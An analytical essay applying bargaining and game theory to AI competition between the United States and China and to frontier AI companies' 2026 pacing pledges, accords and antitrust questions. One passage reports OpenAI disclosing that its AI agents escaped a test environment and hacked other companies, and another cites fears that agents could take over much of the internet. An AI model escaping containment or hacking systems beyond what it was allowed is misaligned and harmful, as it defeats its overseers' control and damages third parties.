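In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for picking one deal from the range. Each party's gain is the amount it gets beyond its outside option, and the parties choose the deal that makes the product of their gains largest. If A and B are dividing 10 units and their outside options are worth 4 and 2, A gets 6 and B gets 4. Each gains 2, so the product is 4. If A got 7, the gains would be 3 and 1, and the product would be 3. In a simple division like this one, each party gets its outside option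 plus half of what is left after both outside options are subtracted. Nash proved that no other rule meets four conditions at once: no available deal is better for both parties than the one chosen, parties in identical positions are treated alike, the result doesn't depend on the units in which each party measures its payoff, and removing deals that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the result.

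Under this rule, a lead in AI gets the leader better terms if it improves the leader's outside option or worsens the follower's. If a longer lead changes the outside options to 5 and 1, the split becomes 7 and 3. A danger that lowers both outside options by the same amount doesn't change the split. If they fall to 3 and 1, the split is still 6 and 4, although both sides now gain more by agreeing. But if the danger lowers only A's outside option, from 4 to 3, A's share falls to 5.5. A leader therefore has a reason to play down the risks of its own systems.

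In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining, two parties take turns proposing a division, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by a fraction called the discount factor. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the proposer's share is *v*. If the other party refuses, it becomes the proposer in the next round and gets *v*, which is worth 0.9*v* today. The first proposer therefore has to offer 0.9*v* and keeps 1 − 0.9*v*. Setting *v* equal to 1 − 0.9*v* gives *v* = 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%.

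Patience matters most here. If A's discount factor is 0.9 and B's is 0.8, A gets 71% when it proposes first and 64% when B does. A country that leads in AI bargains well if delay does it little harm, for instance because its lead is growing. If its rival is catching up, delay weakens the leader's position, however far ahead it is today.

A small lead might not help A. If A could only use its outside option by walking out, it would not give up a share of about 5 in the talks to get 4 elsewhere. But countries keep developing AI while they negotiate. If racing during the talks brings A and B returns equivalent to 4 and 2, they bargain only over the remaining 4 units. A then gets 6.1 if it proposes first and 5.9 if B does, which is close to Nash's answer of 6.

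Both theories predict a deal whenever some range of deals would benefit both sides, and in Rubinstein's model the second party accepts the first offer. To explain failure, Fearon considered three things the theories leave out: facts that one side hides, promises that one side will not keep, and stakes that can't be divided.

### Hidden strengths

If each of the two states in the $100 example is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no split satisfies both. Rational leaders with the same evidence should agree on the odds, so Fearon traces such a disagreement to facts that only one side knows. That side could share them, but it would also gain by exaggerating, so the other side has little reason to believe it.

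Suppose A makes a final offer over the 10 units. Its own outside option is 4, and it thinks B's is equally likely to be 2 (a weak B) or 5 (a strong B). If A offers 5, B accepts in either case, and A keeps 5. If A offers 2, a weak B accepts and A keeps 8, but a strong B refuses and A falls back on 4. The low offer gives A 6 on average, so A makes it. The talks then fail half the time, even though a deal with a strong B was possible. B can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would make the same announcement. For a similar model, Fearon proves that announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war.

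He illustrates the problem with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its own army had improved. But Russia would not have believed mere claims about Japanese strength, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work.

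A developer with a strong unreleased model may have difficulty proving its strength to a rival, because the details that would convince the rival might also help it copy the model. Actions that require a sacrifice are more convincing than words, but they can be ambiguous. China gives up computing power by ordering few H200 chips, which might show that it can manage without them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew a different conclusion, saying that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If Beijing is more optimistic than that, each government may overestimate how well it would do without a deal.

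Hidden information is probably only part of the explanation. Anyone can test a released model, so secrecy mostly concerns unreleased systems, stocks of chips and how much danger a government will accept. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that hidden information explains long conflicts poorly, since opponents in a civil war usually know each other's strength after a few years. Learning more can even make war more likely. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and became more willing to fight as it found out. More openness about AI programmes would help only if what the parties learned reassured them.

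### Promises that a stronger party would not keep

A commitment problem occurs when parties fail to agree because one cannot assure the other that it will keep its promise once its position has improved. This can happen even if neither side hides anything.

Suppose A and B can share 5 units in each of two periods. By racing now, A can secure 4 units in each period. B then gets 0.5 per period, and the race destroys the other 0.5. If A waits, B catches up and can limit A to 1 unit in the second period.

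| | A, first period | A, second period | A in total | B in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A races now | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| The best offer that B would keep | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| An equal share of the gain, if promises were binding | 4.25 | 4.25 | 8.5 | 1.5 |

A will not accept less than 8 units. B can give A all 5 units in the first period, but after catching up B will give A only 1, whatever B promised earlier. A can therefore count on at most 5 + 1 = 6, so it races. Together they end up with 9 units instead of 10.

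Powell found the same logic in models of preventive war, coups and civil conflict, and he states it as a general condition. Let *M* be what a party can secure by acting alone from a given date onwards, *T* the total to divide, and *δ* the discount factor. If B's power is growing, bargaining breaks down when

*δM*<sub>B</sub>(next) − *M*<sub>B</sub>(now) > *T* − [*M*<sub>A</sub>(now) + *M*<sub>B</sub>(now)].

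The left side measures the shift in power over one period, and the right side is the surplus that a deal would save. In the example, *δ* is 1. B can secure 1 now (0.5 in each period) and 4 once it has caught up, so the shift is 3. The surplus is 10 − (8 + 1) = 1. The shift exceeds the surplus by 2, which is the amount by which B's best offer falls short.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If a war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, a very patient state in Powell's model prefers to fight once it expects its chance of victory to fall by more than about 11 percentage points in a single period. A sudden fall of 30 points would therefore lead to war, but three falls of 10 points need not. For AI, a period is roughly the time two governments need to renegotiate. If a system became a decisive weapon between one summit and the next, they could not adjust their bargain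 quickly enough. Slower development would make the shift in each period smaller, so an agreement to slow development would ease the commitment problem that makes such an agreement hard to reach.

The United States is in A's position if it thinks China will overcome the American lead in chips. China is in A's position if it expects American AI to become so powerful that American promises would no longer mean anything. For China, the equivalent of racing now might include sabotage or war. Fearon points out that a declining state can reason this way without fearing an attack, because it already fears the peace it will have to accept later. In 1914, Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to remove Germany's reason to strike first, but a stronger Russia would have had no reason to keep the promise. Fearon thinks Germany's fear of the later peace, combined with other causes,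 made war more likely.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies these arguments to AI and considers commitment problems the larger danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that a preventive war would follow. Leaders who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and they are unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. If so, preventive war is less likely, but the same disbelief would also make leaders less willing to make concessions for an agreement.

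Uncertainty can help in another way. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive AI advantage against its adversaries. It concludes that such a promise would be hard to make if the adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain the advantage and abuse it, but more effective if they were unsure. The two-period example shows why. Suppose A thinks B may fail to catch up, in which case A could still secure 4 in the second period. A deal becomes possible if A puts the chance that B will catch up at one third or less, because A's expected payoff from waiting is then at least 5 + 3 = 8.

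Better verification would not solve the problem in the example, because A already knows what B will do. Katzke and Futerman note that verification gives each side confidence that the other is complying but does not change the payoffs. That confidence is enough in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, but not in this example.

A related commitment problem arises when whoever breaks the agreement first gains an advantage. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a renewed race if it breaks the agreement first and a 40% chance if B does, and each side loses the equivalent of 15% of the prize by racing. A will then keep the agreement only if it gets at least 45% of the benefits (60% minus 15%), and B will keep it only if A gets at most 55%. If the chances are instead 70% and 30%, A needs at least 55% and B will accept A getting at most 45%, so no division would keep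 both sides in the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging AI agreements by how much the first defector would improve its chance of winning the race.

Guarding against a breakout can also use more resources than the agreement saves. Powell shows that a state may prefer to fight if permanent deterrence is too expensive. In the two-period example, a standby programme that used 0.3 units per party each period would consume 1.2 units in total, more than the 1 unit that a deal preserves.

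### A prize that only one can have

Some stakes seem impossible to divide. In 1870, France and Prussia quarrelled over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and nobody proposed that two candidates rule alternately. The race to build superintelligence looks similar, since only one party can be first.

Fearon considers indivisible stakes the weakest of the three explanations. States can compensate the loser with money or with concessions on other issues, or they can draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. Powell treats indivisible stakes as another commitment problem. Suppose two countries have equal chances of winning a race for an indivisible prize worth 10, but racing would destroy 2 of that value. Each expects 4 from racing and 5 from tossing a coin. If they still race, it is because the loser of the toss would not accept the result.

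This argument applies well to frontier AI. Only one party can be first, but many can share the medicines, revenue and computing power that follow. Sharing them is difficult because the winner might become strong enough to take everything back. An agreement that names the winner in advance would fail for the same reason, since the country meant to come second could keep developing its own AI.

### Why patient parties hold out for better terms

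Even a deal that both sides would keep can be hard to reach. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models two states that must choose between two deals, each favouring a different state. Both are worse off without an agreement, and the standoff lasts until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal, in which either can gain by cheating until the other notices.

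Patience makes cheating less attractive, as in the repeated game earlier, but it also makes the better deal more worth waiting for. If that deal brings a state an extra 0.4 units a year forever, the gain is worth 0.8 units today if the state discounts the future at 50% a year, and 8 units if it is more patient and discounts at 5%.

The next table applies his formulas to invented numbers. Each deal divides one unit a year between the two states. One deal gives the first state 0.7 and the second 0.3, and the other reverses these shares. Each state loses 0.5 a year without an agreement, and a state that cheats gets 1.5 a year until the other side notices.

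| Discount rate per year | Longest delay in detecting cheating that both deals survive | Average wait for a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 year | 0.5 years |
| 10% | 5.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 5% | 10.2 years | 5 years |

The waiting times are averages for talks that do not succeed immediately. Impatient states settle quickly but have to detect cheating soon, while patient states can tolerate slow detection but may spend years arguing over terms.

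Fearon finds this pattern in trade talks and in the early Cold War. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority expired. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. In 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort" to match American arms production. He accepted the cost of an arms race because he expected the Soviet Union to give in first. Bessent's judgement that China is many years behind in chips could support the same strategy today.

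The model also explains some empty agreements. If governments expect that no deal would be enforceable, they have no reason to bargain hard, and they may sign something vague or discuss only how to make enforcement possible. The US-China incident channel, which has no published definition of an incident, fits this pattern. This is weak evidence, since the channel is new and officials may not have done the technical work yet.

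The main objection to Fearon's model is that it allows only two deals, while real negotiators can split the difference. In Rubinstein's model, patient parties with full information agree at once. Fearon concedes that bargaining theory makes no clear prediction when information is incomplete. Under some conditions it even predicts the opposite of his result, with delay disappearing as the parties become more patient. But those conditions are narrow: one side makes all the offers, only the other side has private information, and both know that a deal would benefit them. In other models, strong parties hold out to prove their strength, no matter how many compromises are available. Fearon's model also has equilibria in which one side gives in immediately, so it shows that patience can cause long delays but not that it always will.

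His historical evidence can be read in other ways. Discount rates are hard to measure, and complicated subjects or disputes at home also slow talks. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that most American officials in the 1950s preferred an unrestricted arms race to any agreement they could get. If he is right, there was no bargaining range, and Dulles wasn't holding out for a better deal.

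For frontier AI, the obstacle depends on how long governments expect the contest to last. Governments that expect one system to settle it soon are in the top row of the table, where agreements fail unless monitoring is fast. Those that expect decades of rivalry can enforce more but have a stronger reason to insist on favourable terms. Agreements for a limited period may help because, in Fearon's model, states waste less time bargaining over terms that will not bind them for long. China and the United States already make such agreements in trade. In November, China extended its suspension of a 24% tariff on American goods for just two months, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Limited agreements help less if both sides expect the first terms to become the model for every renewal.

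### Payments, linked issues and small steps

Side payments can widen the range or replace a promise that isn't credible. In the two-period example, B could pay A between 2 and 3 units from other resources in the first period, on top of the 5 it already offers. With a payment of 2.5, A would end up with 8.5 and B with 1.5, more than either gets if A races. The payment works because it comes before B grows stronger. B would have to pay in instalments while A held back, because otherwise A could accept the full payment and then race.

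Advanced chips are risky to offer in a deal because they are a source of power. Fearon describes the same difficulty with territory. In 1939, Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands, partly because it feared that he would use them to press for more. Fearon adds that such a dispute need not end in war if the states can transfer power in small enough portions. A government could do this with chips by varying their grade, number and delivery date. Trump has suggested that China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Such a delay would limit the shift in power. In the reported remark, however, he did not ask for Chinese restraint in return.

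Linking issues lets each party give way where it cares less. Suppose a testing rule benefits A by 3 and harms B by 1, while a tariff cut benefits B by 3 and harms A by 1. Each party would reject the measure that harms it if that measure were proposed alone, but both gain 2 from the package. In the 2026 talks, the clearest link is between two trade issues. VOA reports that Beijing has made larger farm purchases conditional on tariff reductions covering $30 billion of goods in each direction. AI was on the same agenda in Shenzhen, but neither government has publicly offered trade concessions or access to models in exchange for limits on AI.

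Chips have so far been a source of pressure in US-China relations. They did not come up in Trump's opening remarks to Xi or in China's account of their meeting, and analysts told CNA that Beijing was ready to retaliate in kind against further American restrictions. Linking chips to other issues is risky because a quarrel over one issue can stop progress on another. Following MacCarthy and Schonander's advice to keep export controls out of the testing talks would avoid this risk, but it would also rule out concessions on those controls that might secure a more demanding agreement.

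The remedy the two governments use most is to take small steps. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said they might begin with farm trade, which is easier than AI or chips, to show results and build trust. The alert channel and the planned exchange of testing methods are small steps within AI. A step builds more trust if a party that meant to cheat would be unlikely to take it. Farm purchases reveal little about a government's readiness to slow its AI developers, but a prompt report of an embarrassing accident would reveal more, because the government would have to accept the embarrassment.

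Sharing the benefits of AI could address the commitment problem if the party that is growing stronger gives its rival something of lasting value beforehand. Fearon finds a precedent in the European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others gain as well, to give them less reason to attack it. In the two-period example, B would have to raise what A can secure in the second period from 1 to 3. A would then get 8 by waiting, and B would get 2 instead of 1. Access to a model over the internet would be poor compensation, because the owner can cut it off later. A copy of the model's weights would be harder to take back, but it would also let another party misuse the model or build on it.

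Benefit-sharing has played no visible part in the 2026 talks between the United States and China. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two months later, Bessent called American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that relies on its lead for protection is unlikely to give up part of it to reassure its rival.

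## How do firms change the bargain between states?

The bargaining models so far treat each country as having a single set of interests. But a government also has to get an agreement accepted at home, including, for frontier AI, by the companies that would have to carry it out. These companies can block a deal that both governments want. They can also make their own pledges and control technology that governments use as leverage.

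### Bargaining abroad and at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam described this problem in 1988 as a two-level game. Negotiators from different states bargain with each other, and each also bargains with the groups at home whose support the deal needs. A negotiator's win-set is all the deals that he or she could get accepted at home. Two governments can agree only on a deal that lies in both win-sets.

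Acceptance sometimes means a formal vote, such as the two-thirds majority a treaty needs in the US Senate. It can also be informal. A company with no legal right to block a rule may still stop it by threatening to move abroad or refusing to explain how its systems work.

Suppose a scale of strictness runs from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a complete pause). One government accepts anything up to 6, and its rival insists on at least 4, so they can agree on any level from 4 to 6. Now suppose firms in the first country can block an agreement and refuse anything above 3. No agreement is then possible, even though neither government has changed its position. To reach one, the rival has to accept 3, the firms have to accept 4, or the first government has to overcome the firms' resistance. Compensating the firms for accepting 4, perhaps by paying for some of their safety work, may be easier than changing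 the rival's mind.

### Does a narrow win-set help a negotiator?

Putnam argued that resistance at home can strengthen a negotiator, who can truthfully say that a less favourable deal would never pass. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, American negotiators reminded Panama that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But when fewer deals could pass at home, the talks are also more likely to fail.

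The strictness scale shows how large the advantage is. Suppose a deal of strictness *s* is worth 6 − *s* to the first government, which prefers lax rules, and *s* − 4 to its rival. Having no deal is worth 0 to each. The table uses Nash's rule from the previous section, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two governments' gains.

| Strictest rule the firms allow | Deal | Government's gain | Rival's gain |
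|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | None | 0 | 0 |

A limit of 5 makes no difference, because it only removes deals that the governments would not have chosen. A limit between 4 and 5 helps the government at its rival's expense, and a limit below 4 leaves both with nothing.

The government would have to know the rival's minimum to aim for that narrow band. Suppose it must decide before the talks whether to bind itself to a limit of 4.5, when the rival's minimum could be 4 or 5. With the limit, the government gains 1.5 if the minimum is 4 and nothing if the minimum is 5. Without the limit, the governments settle at 5 if the minimum is 4 and at 5.5 if it is 5, so the government gains 1 or 0.5. Binding itself is worthwhile only if the rival's minimum is more likely to be 4 than 5.

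The historical evidence gives Putnam's claim limited support. In the case studies in *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), which he edited with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson, leaders seldom deliberately restricted their own freedom to make concessions, and the tactic rarely worked when they tried it. It also works only if the rival believes the limit is real, and governments have a reason to exaggerate the limit, just as they do their outside options. American negotiators would find it hard to blame such a limit on the leading AI companies today, since several of those companies' chiefs have publicly asked for stricter rules.

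The president is the tighter limit in Washington. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that when the head of Anthropic called for a slower pace in September, Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Congress may be more willing. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted for an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

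Congress cannot make the president negotiate with China, however, and some of what it wants would make a deal harder. Wiblin expects majorities in both parties to support stronger export controls on chips, and thinks these would improve the American position in treaty talks. The controls would do this by leaving China worse off without a deal. But if Congress wrote them into law, a president could no longer offer to relax them in exchange for Chinese restraint.

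### What firms bring to the bargain

Companies affect a win-set most directly by lobbying. They can narrow it by opposing a rule or widen it by supporting one, and they don't all want the same thing. Nvidia gains from selling chips to China, while Anthropic wants the US government to maintain export controls.

Companies also know more about the systems than governments do. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that it is mainly the laboratories building new models that understand their strengths and weaknesses, so a sudden advance could catch governments unprepared. American companies invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. A government negotiating a limit on training therefore depends on its own developers to tell it what it would lose by accepting the limit, and they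 can overstate or understate the loss depending on whether they oppose or want the limit.

A company can also join a pledge directly, as several did in 2026. Its promise can take effect without a treaty or new law, but it binds nobody else.

Finally, companies supply technology that other countries need. Segal notes that companies could cut a weaker state off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over tax or regulation. A government can use this dependence as leverage only if it controls the companies, and the American government's control is incomplete. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even as American forces were using its Claude model to support operations in Iran.

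Segal thinks that the interests of China's technology companies and the state sometimes diverge, but that the Communist Party is clearly in command. If so, Beijing can promise more credibly than Washington that its developers will obey an agreement. But by Putnam's logic it loses a bargaining tool, because it can't easily claim that its companies would block a deal.

### What the companies asked for in 2026

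On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, they asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to slow automated AI development. By the next day, the letter had more than 1,200 signatories. Fortune (2026) reported that they included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

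The letter's signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A company loses little by supporting such an option, so the letter is better evidence of worry among staff than of what their employers would accept.

They were worried because OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

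On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) turned the general idea into a plan. Amodei argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors (recursive self-improvement), and because he feared that a more capable group of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also argued that a delay in 2023 would have been of little use, since researchers could have learned little about deception or loss of control from the weaker models of that time, but that they could now use the extra time to study such behaviour directly.

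His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
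3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

A company can take the first step alone. The second requires the consent of its rivals and probably the US government, and the third requires China's. Amodei said the steps need not happen strictly in order.

Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. In China, the state-run Global Times interpreted the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto. Amodei made that interpretation easier by asking China to cooperate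 on safety while supporting chip restrictions that would deny it the means to catch up.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into other systems
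- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet and establish common standards. The text adds that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

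Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The same article reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chip designer AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose who assesses it and by what standard.

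None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord includes a weaker version of the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan and omits the plan's limits on pace.

That may explain why the accord attracted companies that disagree about slowing AI development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a significant positive step" and a starting point for industry-wide standards. He praised its controls and audits, which cost a company some money and reduce its privacy somewhat, but said nothing in those remarks about slowing down. On the strictness scale, the signatories settled near the lowest level that any of them would accept.

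Several companies asked for further controls on AI on 30 November. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed American legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. One possible speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

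Some American lawmakers want to go further than any of these companies. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough*. By 2 December, Congress had passed no new law on the subject.

### Why would a company ask for limits?

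The simplest explanation is that a company wants assurance that its rivals will slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms could end up in a race that neither wanted because each feared that the other would race. A law that binds both would remove that fear.

Assurance becomes harder as the number of rivals grows. In the stag hunt from the first section, a party held back only if it was at least two-thirds sure that the other would. Suppose a company has four rivals, each 90% likely to pace, and a single racer would spoil the result. If their choices are independent, the chance that all four pace is about 66%, just below the two-thirds threshold. This gives a company a reason to prefer a law even when it mostly trusts its competitors. Amodei makes the same point in his second essay: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

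Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Sacks argues that only large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, for example, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend half.

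The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a similar case and also questions the independence of the evaluators. It reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that depends on a developer for so much money has a reason not to offend that developer, even if the developer didn't intend this.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race while it prepared to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's speed can preserve a leader's advantage, so a leader might propose one even if it saw little danger.

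Both motives can lead a company to support the same audit law, so the specific rules it favors are better evidence of its motive than its general enthusiasm for regulation. A company that mainly wanted to exclude newcomers would prefer rules that also cover small developers. One that mainly feared a race would care most about rules for its strongest rivals. Exempting small developers would answer much of Sacks's objection, but it would leave a gap, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

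Amodei's proposal contains some terms that a purely self-interested company would be unlikely to choose. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Anthropic also says that it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Such a delay is a bigger sacrifice than publishing an essay, although outsiders cannot easily tell how much of it the company would have needed anyway. The evidence fits a mixture of the two motives better than either alone, and lawmakers can judge a rule by its effects on safety and competition without deciding which motive is stronger.

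### Competition law

An agreement between two companies to hold back AI development resembles in form a cartel's agreement to hold back output. Under either agreement, each member gains if all comply, but each is tempted to break it. Competition law exists partly to make such agreements fail, because they lead to higher prices or worse products for customers.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and naked restrictions on output, as illegal without asking about their effects or motives. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm. If a court put a pacing agreement in the first group, the safety argument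 would probably not make it legal.

The legal risk depends heavily on what the companies agree to and how they word it. A joint promise to slow development is risky, while a joint investment in safety research that lets each company set its own timetable is much safer. The law therefore most hinders a joint slowdown, the part of Amodei's second step that would do most to end a race.

The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Officials of both parties are sceptical too. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging."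 Jonathan Kanter, President Biden's antitrust chief at the Justice Department, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

Kanter's answer covers only part of what the companies want. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. Companies could share warnings about dangerous model behaviour in a similar way, but the 2014 statement does not settle whether they may coordinate how fast they develop models or when they release them. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection.

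A company can avoid the problem by acting alone, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Anthropic did not need its rivals' consent to admit evaluators or delay a training run, and OpenAI could match the promise to admit evaluators on its own. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy also works without a contract, as long as each firm can see what the other does and respond. But this unspoken coordination becomes harder as the number of companies grows, and a company that only hopes others will follow may stop waiting.

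Governments can remove the antitrust obstacle by imposing the limit themselves. If Congress required companies to wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next, developers would be obeying a law and would not need to agree with each other. The same applies internationally. American and Chinese developers could not safely negotiate a joint slowdown by themselves, because the Sherman Act also covers trade with foreign nations, but their governments could negotiate one and then each bind its own companies.

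### Do companies keep voluntary pledges?

In 2023, AI companies made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and research. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

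These scores measure visible compliance, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. A company may protect its weights well and say little about it, partly because details could help a thief. But a rival or a foreign government could not have relied on public information to check whether a low-scoring company had kept its promise.

The evidence on the newer pledges is thinner. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on Amodei's second essay, thezvi writes that companies have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. This is one commentator's judgement. But the conflict he describes is real, and it would be sharper if the inspectors came from another country.

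Firms tend to keep voluntary pledges when doing so requires little sacrifice. The 2023 record fits this pattern only loosely, since security is expensive but also protects a firm's own assets. The 2026 accord has the same weakness as the earlier commitments, because it sets no penalty and no common measure of success. Its outside auditors could make breaches easier to notice, but only if they publish their findings or report them to someone who can act.

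### When firms can choose where to operate

Companies can evade a government's binding rules or leave its market. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a game between regulators and firms in an article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, each company chooses to comply or evade. The government can tolerate evasion or respond with tougher enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad. A company can also withdraw from the market.

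Within one country, the game can end in no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal. Suppose, for illustration, that a market is worth 10 to a developer, compliance costs 4, and the penalty for evasion is 10. If the government catches one evader in five, evasion costs 2 on average and the developer evades. If it catches three in five, evasion costs 6 and the developer complies. If compliance and evasion each cost 12, more than the market is worth, the developer leaves.

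Competition between countries adds pressure to relax the rules. Suppose strict rules are worth 3 to each of two countries that adopts them, and hosting the whole AI industry is worth 8. Developers go to the country with laxer rules, or split evenly between them if the rules are the same.

| Two regulators | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 7, 7 | 3, 8 |
| **A lax** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

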